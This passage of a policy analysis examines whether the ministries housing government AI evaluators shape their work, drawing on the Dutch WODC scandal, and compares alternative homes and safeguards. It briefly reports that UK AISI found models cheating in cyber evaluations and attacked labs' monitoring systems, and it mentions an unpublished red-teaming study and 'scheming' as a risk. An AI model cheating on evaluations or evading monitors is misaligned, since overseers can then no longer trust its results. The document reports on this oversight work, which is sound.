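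None of the three designs gives researchers a clear right to publish. The outside-researcher design comes closest, and Canada's version comes closer than Singapore's. Canada could also add this right most easily, without a new law, through a clause in the CIFAR agreement letting scientists publish after giving the department a month to object on security grounds. The department would still decide what counted as a security objection, so the clause would work better if it also required the department to send its objections in writing to an outsider.

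## How to tell whether a parent ministry shapes the work

No public document shows a ministry telling its AI evaluator to change a finding, but such documents are rarely released. Judging whether a ministry shapes the work therefore depends mostly on indirect signs, almost all of which have more than one possible cause.

### What counts as influence

A ministry influences its evaluator if the evaluator's topics, findings, wording or timing would have been different under another parent. Nobody can observe that directly, but some comparisons approximate it. UK AISI moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so outsiders can compare its work before and after. CAISI and Japan's institute, which have different parents, got matching scores when they ran the same hacking test on GLM-5.2. Probably neither ministry interfered with the scoring, since it is much less likely that both did so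 to the same degree.

The American evaluator has been part of the Commerce Department since 2023, but its published reports switched from American models to Chinese ones after the government changed in 2025. Commerce's mission stayed the same, so it can't explain the switch by itself. The department also got a new secretary, though, so the switch is weaker evidence against the influence of its leaders.

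Influence of this kind isn't necessarily wrong. Ministers fund evaluators with public money and must answer for them, so they can reasonably say which dangers worry them most. According to Onderzoekscommissie WODC II's *Ongemakkelijk onderzoek* (2019), the report of an official Dutch inquiry, a ministry may help decide what its researchers study but not how they study it. Influence becomes improper when an official presses researchers so hard that political, commercial or other non-scientific interests guide their work.

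The inquiry turned this into questions for each stage of a study. Was the study designed to produce the answer the client wanted? Did non-scientific interests determine the method, the analysis or the write-up? Did officials publish it early or late for policy reasons, or distort it in a press release?

By this standard, President Trump's instruction to evaluate Chinese models was direction, though an order to pick benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly would have been interference. The June 2026 request that CAISI stop publishing is harder to classify. Holding back a working attack method protects people, but the Dutch inquiry objected to holding back a report until a policy is ready.

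### The WODC affair

The Dutch rule came out of a scandal at the justice ministry, which has its own research centre, the WODC. The ministry set up the centre in the early 1970s because university research arrived late and often didn't answer the questions officials had asked. The ministry's *Integrale beleidsreactie op de rapporten van de onderzoekscommissies inzake het WODC* (2019) describes the centre as a directorate that the ministry funds from its own budget. UK AISI has a similar position within DSIT.

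In December 2017 the television programme *Nieuwsuur* reported that senior officials had steered supposedly independent studies of Dutch drug policy for years, and that a researcher's internal complaint had brought no result. The justice minister appointed three inquiries, one of which concluded that the researcher had complained in good faith and with good reason.

Another committee, Onderzoekscommissie WODC I, examined the three drug studies themselves, reading thousands of e-mails and looking into 16 incidents. Its report, *Betrouwbaar onderzoek* (2018), found all three studies reliable. It also found one improper attempt at influence, in which a ministry manager pressed WODC too hard and for too long to give a contract to a particular institute. WODC gave it to Radboud University instead. Separately, an official urged researchers to delete a passage because of how politicians might see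 it. The researchers removed the term "harm reduction" and kept the rest.

In another incident, a supervisory committee of outside experts and officials had already approved the summary of a study when a ministry manager contacted WODC's director, who then pushed the researcher to change a passage. She refused, he treated her badly, and a colleague eventually negotiated new wording. The inquiry decided that this wasn't interference, and that the new wording better reflected the views of everyone the researchers had interviewed. Someone who knew only that the text had changed after the ministry got in touch would probably have decided that it was.

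Onderzoekscommissie WODC II, the inquiry that drew the line between "what" and "how", examined WODC's whole relationship with the ministry and was harsher. It held 65 interviews, surveyed 673 people and reconstructed four studies from drafts and e-mails. Of the 51 WODC employees who completed the survey, 29% reported unwanted influence from the ministry in the previous two years. About 10% knew of an unwelcome report that had come out late or not at all. Three said their head of department or director had asked them to change conclusions against their judgement.

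WODC staff who described attempts by officials to influence studies said most had failed. The committee thought it plausible that officials had succeeded in at least a few studies, mainly on politically sensitive subjects, but it found no sign of large-scale changes. It also warned that, even without pressure, researchers may avoid questions because they expect the minister to dislike the answers.

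Survey respondents identified 25 studies that officials had influenced or tried to influence. WODC carried out or commissioned about 1,640 studies between 2000 and 2017, so the known rate is roughly 1.5%, although the 25 studies cover a slightly longer period. The true rate may be higher because researchers are reluctant to admit that they gave in.

Suppose AI evaluators had the same rate. The chance that ten reports in a row were all untouched would be

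0.985^10 = 0.86

An investigator who read every e-mail behind those ten reports would therefore probably find no interference. AI evaluations may be more politically sensitive than the average Dutch justice study, which would raise the rate of interference. But most of these institutes have published so few reports on named models that a clean record is weak evidence of independence.

The minister kept WODC inside the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, which promised it a separate building, a chief science officer, an outside monitor and a regulation protecting its independence. Officials would have to request research on a standard form and send comments to researchers only through the supervisory committee. These two rules would also make influence easier to detect, because they would leave a record for the next inquiry.

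### Signs that outsiders can measure

Outsiders can't read an evaluator's e-mails, but they can count and compare what it publishes. The mission text is the easiest to check. In August 2024, NIST presented its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as a way to "advance safe and trustworthy AI innovation for all." NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, uses "national security" four times, including in the headline, and never uses "safety". But wording is easy to change. Britain also replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its institute's name and kept most of the institute's work, so a change of text matters much more if the topics change too.

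To measure an evaluator's choice of topics, someone could work out what share of its publications each year covers each subject. They should compare those shares with those of evaluators under other parents in the same year, because interests sometimes shift across the whole field. For example, interest in cyber attacks rose almost everywhere after Claude Mythos, whatever the local ministry wanted.

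Papers on methods need to be counted separately from model assessments. NIST's *CAISI Research Blog* covers subjects such as red-teaming competitions and the science of AI measurement. These posts are useful, but most can't embarrass a particular company, so counting them as assessments would make CAISI look more open than it is.

The right way to check for ministry influence based on developers' nationality is to compare the models an evaluator tested with the ones it reported on. For example, CAISI's list of full evaluations since 2025 includes only Chinese models, but CAISI has also tested American models separately.

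Delay is harder to measure because evaluators rarely say when they finished a test. The time from a model's release to the report is a rough substitute. The American and British institutes took four weeks for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024. CAISI took a little over four weeks for GLM-5.2, and the American and British institutes took one week for Kimi K3. Japan's institute took 15 weeks for GLM-5.2 and 11 for GLM-5.3, probably because it was still building its testing team.

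None of these delays looks like a ministry's attempt to protect anyone. It would be more suspicious if an institute regularly took longer to publish results its ministry disliked. WODC's reports normally have to come out within six weeks of completion, so a late one is easy to spot. None of the AI evaluators seems to have such a deadline.

The best sign of a ministry's influence is the gap between a report and its press release, because the ministry puts its own name on the release. Two readers could separately mark each claim in the release as supported, exaggerated or contradicted by the report, then compare their answers. The Dutch inquiry heard of a press release that didn't match the study it announced, and of officials who deliberately gave a study little publicity. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's statement on the DeepSeek evaluation would do badly in this test because it claimed more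 than his own scientists had.

### How much CAISI has published

The number of tests that an evaluator completes but doesn't publish could be the most informative measure, and CAISI has given half of what is needed to calculate it. By 5 May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations. By then it and its predecessor had published five full reports, two on American models in 2024 and three on Chinese ones since. Taking the total as exactly 40,

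5 / 40 = 12.5%

The total was more than 40, so the true share is a little lower. At least seven out of eight evaluations had no full public report.

However, it isn't clear what the 40 includes. NIST gives the figure as "more than 40 such evaluations" straight after describing what its agreements with developers allow. The Chinese companies had no such agreements. If the figure covers only tests done under agreements, the three reports on Chinese models don't belong in the calculation, and the share falls to

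2 / 40 = 5%

Counting models instead of reports raises the figure to at most 7 out of 40, or 17.5%, because the first DeepSeek report covered three models. So the published share is between 5% and 17.5%, depending on the definition.

Even with the exact percentage of results published, outsiders couldn't tell who kept the others private or whether they had a good reason. Some of the models were unreleased, and the newer agreements allow classified testing. To judge the ministry's role, outsiders would need the total broken down by year, developer's country and reason for not publishing. NIST could release that breakdown without revealing any test results.

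### Other explanations and how to separate them

A suspicious pattern in any of these measures could come from someone other than the ministry. The table lists the main alternative explanations, the comparison that would help test each, and the evidence from the cases so far.

| Other explanation | Useful comparison | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The president or prime minister | The same ministry under different leaders | CAISI's reports switched to Chinese models after the change of president |
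| Security agencies | Reports on cyber attacks against reports on subjects that don't concern these agencies | CAISI published cyber scores for Chinese models, with American scores beside them, after the June 2026 request |
| Company confidentiality | The same company's models at evaluators with different parents; American models that anyone can download | Britain published an awkward report on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra; CAISI has published no full report on gpt-oss |
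| Money | The same institute before and after its budget changes | Japan's institute began publishing scores for named models after its funding rose; CAISI's appropriation stayed flat while its published work changed |
| Staff choices | The same institute before and after its scientific leaders change | Canada's programme directors, who are outside scientists, chose to leave human extinction for later |

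Companies deserve more suspicion than they usually get in arguments about ministries. Onderzoekscommissie WODC II cites a 2018 survey of Dutch university staff by the newspaper *NRC Handelsblad*, in which just over a tenth of respondents reported unwanted influence from business clients and the same share reported it from government clients. An evaluator that needs a company's consent to test that company's next model is in a similar position to a university that needs a client's next contract.

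The comparison involving OpenAI is a good one. The British institute's report shows that OpenAI doesn't prevent every unflattering publication, but CAISI's agreement with the company may not give CAISI the same freedom.

These explanations can be true together. The White House can work through the commerce secretary, and a ministry can conveniently cite a small budget to avoid paying for a test it dislikes. A comparison should therefore examine one decision at a time. The person who chose to test DeepSeek, the person who chose to publish and the person who wrote the press release may have had different motives.

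Staff choices are the hardest to separate from the ministry's wishes, because scientists who know what their minister wants may choose accordingly. Comparing the projects staff proposed with the ones managers approved would show which projects managers refused, but not which ideas staff never proposed. An anonymous survey could cover those. But even at WODC, people hesitated to come forward because they might be identified, and that risk is greater at an institute as small as CAISI.

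### The unpublished red-teaming study

Some inside evidence comes from an American case. In October 2024 about 40 AI researchers spent two days attacking AI systems at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* says the exercise was part of ARIA, a programme NIST ran with Humane Intelligence, an AI safety company. The researchers found 139 new ways to get the systems to misbehave.

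NIST did not publish the results. The public learned of the study in August 2025, when WIRED wrote about it. In a blog post that September, *unofficial publication* (2025), one participant confirmed that the team had written a report on the weaknesses and the attacks that never came out. The post dates this to January 2025 and invites readers to draw their own conclusions.

The participant hinted that NIST held the report back because of the change of president. This is plausible, since the new administration soon had NIST remove AI safety from its research agreements. But two presidents held office in January 2025, so the date alone doesn't show whether outgoing officials held the report back to avoid a fight or incoming officials stopped it. The participant knew the report existed but may not have known who decided to hold it back.

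There were also nonpolitical reasons to withhold it. Publishing 139 new attacks could help people misuse the systems, and the companies that supplied them might have objected. The usual solution to both problems is to give the companies time to fix the flaws and then publish a version without the most dangerous details. Nearly a year later, neither the participant nor The Decoder mentioned such a version.

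The best comparison is a pilot report from the same programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025), which NIST published in November 2025. It covered seven applications from five organizations and included red teaming. The parent ministry, president and research programme were the same as when WIRED reported on the missing study, so there can't have been a general ban on publishing this kind of work.

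The published report used mild scenarios, such as a meal planner and an assistant that shouldn't give away the plots of television programmes, while the unpublished one reportedly showed many new ways to defeat the safeguards of working systems. This more sensitive content may have affected the decision not to publish, but we can't tell from that whether the aim was to protect users, protect companies or avoid political trouble. Neither account points to the Commerce Department in particular. NIST's internal e-mails about the report might settle the question, as WODC's e-mails did for the three drug studies.

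### Verdicts on the country cases

There seems to be no systematic study of whether parent ministries affect what AI institutes publish. The closest is *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, which describes the institutes' functions, such as doing research, funding it and working with companies and universities. It came out in October 2024, a month before the first joint test results, so there was very little output to count. A researcher could now record each institute's publications by date, subject, developer and parent ministry. This would be tedious but would take few resources.

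Until someone does, the verdicts must rest on the individual cases. In the table, "strong" means that the ministry's own public statements show the influence. "Moderate" means that a useful comparison or several separate accounts support the verdict, and "weak" means that another explanation fits about as well. "Very weak" means that the institute has published too little to compare.

| Case | What happened | Main alternative explanation | Did the ministry shape it? | Strength of evidence |
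|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: test scores | CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 matches Japan's | None needed | No sign of it | Moderate |
| US: presentation of results | The secretary's DeepSeek claims went beyond the report | None needed | Yes | Strong |
| US: choice of reports | Since 2025, full evaluations only of Chinese models | The president's plan; company consent | Probably, along with the White House | Moderate |
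| US: 2026 request to stop publishing | White House officials asked and CAISI paused | White House and security officials | It apparently agreed but didn't start it | Moderate |
| US: red-teaming study | NIST never published the report | Change of president; security; companies | Unknown | Weak |
| Britain: topics | The institute dropped bias in 2025 | American pressure; security agencies | Possibly | Weak |
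| Britain: publication | Regular reports on American models | None needed | No sign of it | Moderate |
| Japan | Guides for companies came long before tests of named models | Lack of money and staff; Cabinet Office policy | Perhaps in the guides | Weak |
| Canada | Official wording became more upbeat, but the research barely changed | Change of political mood | In the wording only | Weak |
| Australia | Little testing so far | Lack of staff and equipment | Can't tell | Very weak |
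| France | No public dates for the main results | Slow coordination among members | Can't tell | Very weak |
| Singapore | Mostly guidance and joint exercises | University researchers' choices; limited access to models | Can't tell | Very weak |

The only strong conclusion is about a press statement, partly because press statements are easy to check. If Commerce officials had persuaded CAISI to drop a report on an American model, the website would look the same to outsiders as if no report had ever been planned.

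Judgments about Britain could become firmer soonest, because UK AISI has moved from DSIT to the Cabinet Office and kept publishing. On 21 July 2026, the day before the government announced the break-up of DSIT, the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Two days later it published early lessons from attacking the systems that frontier AI companies use to monitor their own models. DSIT evidently didn't stop the institute from doing work that could make developers uncomfortable. But both projects began under DSIT, so the second post isn't evidence of what the Cabinet Office prefers. A fair comparison would look at the institute's topics, delays and unflattering reports in the year before the move and the year after it, leaving out the first few months after the move, when the institute was still finishing old projects.

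## The arguments for and against, and the alternative homes

There is little hard evidence of how parent ministries have affected their evaluators, so people who debate where to house an evaluator argue mostly from incentives. Much of the debate is American, because Congress and the White House haven't settled the question.

### The case for an economic ministry

Supporters of the present arrangement argue that companies are more open with a tester that can't punish them. In its June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI asked Congress to require an evaluation of the most capable models before release. CAISI would run the tests and recommend fixes, but the developer would still decide whether to release the model.

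This is a good argument for an evaluator without regulatory powers, but a government could put such an evaluator in any department. UK AISI kept testing American models after it moved to the Cabinet Office. Voluntary cooperation also has limits. Elham Tabassi, who coordinated NIST's risk framework, and two colleagues pointed out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time.

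NIST also has the skills, which is why Michael Kratsios wants CAISI to concentrate on standards. *Options for an AI Governance Entity* (2023), a draft memo from the think tank SCSP, makes the argument more generally. An office inside an existing agency can use that agency's staff and legal powers, and it probably costs less than a new one.

But some of the work needs things that Commerce doesn't have. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, proposed a stronger center called CAISI+ in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. The plan's model is NIST's work on encryption standards, which was mostly a success despite the Dual_EC_DRBG affair. IAPS, a think tank that also published the plan, noted that Commerce can't originate some top-secret work, so CAISI+ would have to borrow secure rooms and computers from the Energy or Defense departments.

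A civilian body can also publish more freely than a security agency, as the analysts quoted by Hindustan Times argued. The record mostly supports them, but CAISI could publish only as long as officials allowed it.

Another argument is that safety and growth both need trusted tests. FAS argued that such tests would lead more people to use AI and help prevent a disaster like the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which set back the whole nuclear industry. That accident happened four years after Congress separated nuclear regulation from promotion, so separation alone doesn't prevent accidents.

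The two goals can agree for the industry and still conflict for a minister. Suppose a test finds a flaw that would take three months to fix, costing the developer $1 billion in sales. If the company releases the model anyway, there is a 4% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of damage. The expected damage is

0.04 × $50 billion = $2 billion

That is twice the cost of the delay, so the industry and the public should both want the fix. But 96 times out of 100, there would have been no accident even without the fix. The minister who supported the delay then faces an angry company and has to explain a $1 billion loss, without being able to point to an accident that the delay prevented.

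Finally, supporters expect that a body useful to business will survive changes of government. Before Trump returned to office, the institute had backers in both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, liked that it "provides services for all entities of government." When Lutnick kept the institute under a new name in 2025, MacKenzie attributed its survival to support from lawmakers, industry groups and the public.

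The US institute survived, but it had to take on new duties, including protecting American technology from foreign regulation. Britain's institute outlasted the growth ministry that housed it, so it must have had other sources of support.

### The case against

Critics object that a ministry's job of promoting growth conflicts with evaluating safety. Transformer reports that lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to departments such as Energy, War or State for this reason. SCSP warned in 2023 that an existing agency's mission could narrow the view of a new office placed inside it. The best counter-example is the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which Commerce signed and officials outside the department wanted eased. This conflict can therefore arise anywhere in a government that wants AI to grow.

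Critics also object that ministers control an evaluator's jobs, money and publications. In the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Caroline Siegel Singh of FAS said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" who would serve the public. She was responding to the White House's involvement, and an evaluator housed elsewhere would also answer to someone.

OpenAI's plan could make this problem worse by having CAISI's director report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet-level official. The director would have more influence in Washington, but NIST would no longer be a layer between the scientists and a politician.

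The third objection is safety campaigners' worry that a ministry will go easy on the companies it is courting. Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose concern was competition, told a House committee in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture because that will stop innovation" (FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Moving the evaluator to another department would still leave it dependent on the companies' consent, and it might lose the goodwill built by the ministry's deals. A legal duty to hand over models would reduce that dependence in any department.

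Public distrust may be the hardest problem to fix. Tabassi and her colleagues argued that people won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and ignores jobs, privacy and inequality. They were writing about a proposed industry-funded body, but CAISI's list of tasks also leaves out these concerns. If Commerce announced that a leading American model was safe, many people would remember what Lutnick said about DeepSeek and doubt the announcement.

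The best answer to such doubts is for someone else to repeat the test, as Japan's institute did with GLM-5.2, but outsiders can rarely do this with an unreleased model.

### The Energy Department and the Hawley-Blumenthal bill

In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King compared four homes for a body that would license frontier models. AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) lists the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, and a committee of agencies like the one that reviews foreign investment. The senators saw advantages in Energy's powerful computers, national laboratories and long experience with secrets. But they chose Commerce in the bill they introduced with Senator Maggie Hassan, according to her office's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*.

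Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chose Energy. They introduced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) on 29 September 2025. It covers developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and would work as follows:

1. The Energy Secretary sets up an evaluation programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law.
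2. Developers must take part. If asked, they must hand over code, training data and model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.
3. The programme runs classified tests, including attacks as skilled as those of serious criminals or foreign spies, and gives the developer a formal report.
4. Within 360 days the Secretary recommends a permanent system of oversight to Congress, and updates the plan every year.
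5. The programme ends after seven years unless Congress renews it.

A company that refused to take part couldn't release its model in the United States and would be fined at least $1 million a day. But companies wouldn't have to pass the tests, so this bill wouldn't stop a developer that handed over everything and got a terrible report from releasing its model.

The bill covers more dangers than CAISI's mission text does. It includes loss of control, "scheming" (a system deceiving the people in charge of it), and serious damage to civil liberties, economic competition and the labour market. The Secretary would have to help Congress judge whether AI might escape human control, and would also have to develop options that could include nationalization.

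The bill's weakness is public access to the results. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, promised "real transparency", but this mainly means companies would have to be open with the government. The tests would be classified, and the bill does not require the department to publish a report on any particular model. The bill also does not protect the programme's staff from the Secretary.

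The Department of Energy isn't neutral about AI either. Transformer reports that the department has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. It also absorbed the half of the Atomic Energy Commission that developed nuclear power, so moving evaluators there would be an odd way to get them out of a department that promotes an industry.

### The security agencies and the White House

An intelligence or defence agency would know more about attackers than Commerce does, could handle secret findings, and would have less reason to protect a company's sales. But it might have its own uses for what it learned. If the NSA found that a model could break into a widely used program, it might prefer to keep the method for spying on other countries. The Dual_EC_DRBG affair is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

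Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified benchmarks and "trusted partners". In FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, critics objected that no outside party had the expertise to catch errors and that nobody had set criteria for becoming a trusted partner. They wanted outside research centres to assess the evaluation standards and NIST to publish criteria.

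Some secrecy is unavoidable. Tabassi and her colleagues warned that a body with early access to every leading company's models would be an obvious target for foreign spies. To guard against this, CAISI+ would keep its own small, heavily protected computer cluster and borrow classified facilities for the most secret tests. That seems better than moving the whole evaluator to an intelligence agency, since most of its work doesn't need to be top secret.

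Moving an evaluator to the White House would give it access to decision-makers. SCSP thought a White House unit could act as neutral ground between departments, though it couldn't regulate directly and would have limited influence over independent agencies. The closest thing to a test of this option is the plan to transfer three senior CAISI officials there, which Reuters described in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

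The White House also has a combined mandate. Jay Clayton, who leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, said the president wanted a group to ensure "that we stay the leaders in superintelligence" and to put Americans' interests first, according to Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. The group has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and the government's responsibilities. An evaluator in the White House would work close to the president, with very little protection from his influence.

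### An independent agency

ControlAI, which campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, wants Congress to take the institute out of Commerce and make it an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency, modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), that could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But the FAA is inside the Transportation Department, which promotes aviation, so copying it wouldn't settle which ministry, if any, should house the agency.

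SCSP thought a new agency could build expertise, respond faster to new technology and deal with risks that fall between departments. But the agency could also be slow and expensive to set up, have trouble hiring, and take decisions away from agencies that know their own industries. Hiring looks like the worst of these problems, because CAISI already struggles to compete with AI companies for staff.

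A federally funded research centre would be a compromise. A separate organization runs such a centre for a government department under a long-term contract. FAS's *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a laboratory for Commerce with enough independence to give objective analysis. The laboratory would also help the department with export promotion and trade negotiations, so its staff would inherit the department's two duties.

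### Hassabis's industry-funded body

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an AI body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. FINRA is a private body that polices American stockbrokers. The industry pays for it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises it. Hassabis proposed that the AI body's board include independent technical experts and open-source representatives.

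The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. A model that scored above certain thresholds would count as frontier, whatever country it came from and whether or not people could download it. This approach is more flexible than the Hawley-Blumenthal threshold, which the Energy Secretary couldn't change without a vote of Congress. A threshold based on computing power could also miss a dangerous model that took less computing power to train.

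Companies would at first volunteer their frontier models for tests up to 30 days before release, so a company that sent its model two days before the launch would comply. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. The body would start by developing tests with the companies, then write its own and keep the questions secret so that nobody could train a model on them. It could even coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

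Kahn (2026) reported in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), the administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input. Bessent had helped develop the plan, which would put the SEC in charge.

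FINRA has critics, though. It can label high-risk brokerages as restricted, but in the first year it labelled none. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, although SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms in securities cases. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, said some large brokerages found it cheaper to pay a fine every few years than to follow the rules.

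Yoshua Bengio understood the practical case for starting with voluntary participation but wanted independent audits and a clear plan for making the rules compulsory. Hassabis told Axios he wanted the body running "before year-end" (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The accord that Trump and the companies signed in September was much weaker. It carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*.

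Hassabis's plan would remove a growth ministry's influence by letting companies pay for the tests. Tabassi and her colleagues compared this with credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They suggested that companies pay only for shared testing equipment and that money from outside the industry fund the rules on what counts as safe. FINRA requires its public board members to outnumber those from industry, but Hassabis's essay doesn't include such a rule.

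The table compares the homes. For the Energy Department and the industry body, it assumes that the proposals become reality as written.

| Home | Access to models | Secrecy | Independence | Expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce, as now | By consent | May publish, but needs other agencies for some top-secret work | Weak; the White House can overrule the department | Measurement and a small, strong testing team |
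| Energy | Required by law, including weights | Classified tests, no duty to publish | Outside Commerce, but works with AI companies | Supercomputers, weapons, national laboratories |
| Intelligence or defence | By consent unless a law requires it | Very high | Better from industry, but has its own uses for findings | Cyber attacks and weapons |
| White House | By consent, with political pressure | Up to the president | Weakest | Mostly borrowed |
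| Independent agency | Depends on its law | Depends on its law | Potentially strongest | Has to recruit it |
| Industry-funded body | Voluntary, later required | Not settled | Free of a ministry, but mostly paid by companies | Could pay well |

The Energy Department's clear advantage in access comes from the legal duty in the bill, and Congress could impose the same duty on companies that deal with CAISI. H.R. 9363 would allow only a study of a move within Commerce. CAISI could get better access and more protection sooner than it could be moved.

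### Safeguards that need no move

A fixed term would make it harder to remove a director quietly. Even a term without legal protection would have made it obvious that Collin Burns was leaving CAISI early. But a term alone doesn't prevent dismissal. The commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the American unemployment figures from inside the Labor Department, has a four-year term. Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, in August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report and long before her term ended. Preventing this would also take legal limits on dismissal. The Supreme Court has been sceptical of such limits, and in 2020 it struck down those protecting the head of the consumer finance bureau. CAISI's director has a lower rank, so the courts might be more willing to allow them.

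The best American example of the right to publish is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes and other accidents. Like an AI evaluator, it can recommend changes but not order them. The law requires it to report on the accidents it investigates and make the reports public. But the board also moved out of the Transportation Department in 1975. The Dutch justice ministry's research centre has a publication deadline and stayed inside the ministry.

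An AI evaluator required to publish its results would need exceptions for working attack methods, weapons information and flaws that a company hasn't fixed yet, but these should cover only the dangerous details and leave the main result public. If a model helped testers make a nerve agent, the public could learn that the model failed the test without learning how to make the agent. OpenAI suggested instead requiring developers to disclose the evaluation's findings and their response. A ministry couldn't easily block these disclosures, but the company would choose the wording.

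CAISI already has part of a third safeguard, a separate budget line, because Congress sets aside money for it each year. That sum is a maximum, so IAPS recommended a minimum. The minimum would matter more under OpenAI's plan. If CAISI missed the legal deadline for a test because it was short of staff or computers, the model's developer could release it without penalty. A government that disliked the tests could then defeat them by underfunding CAISI.

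Outside scientific boards already exist in a few places. Canada's research council guides the CIFAR stream, and the EU's AI Act gives the European AI Office a panel of independent experts who can alert it to dangerous models. NIST has a committee of outside advisers that reviews the whole agency's work. But a board could protect an evaluator's findings only if it saw the unpublished ones, because otherwise it couldn't tell whether a minister had blocked any reports.

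The rarest safeguard is a requirement to publish reasons for withholding a report, and no AI evaluator appears to have one. The closest equivalent covers the transport safety board's recommendations. When the board recommends a change to the Transportation Secretary, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and explain any refusal, and the board publishes the reply. Freedom of information laws similarly require an explanation for a refusal when someone requests a document, as with the Australian briefings.

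An evaluator could publish a short list of completed tests, giving the date, the type of risk and the reason for withholding each report. The list could leave out the names of unreleased models. If CAISI had kept such a list in June 2026, the officials who asked it to stop publishing would have had to give a reason, and anyone could have checked months later whether that reason still applied.
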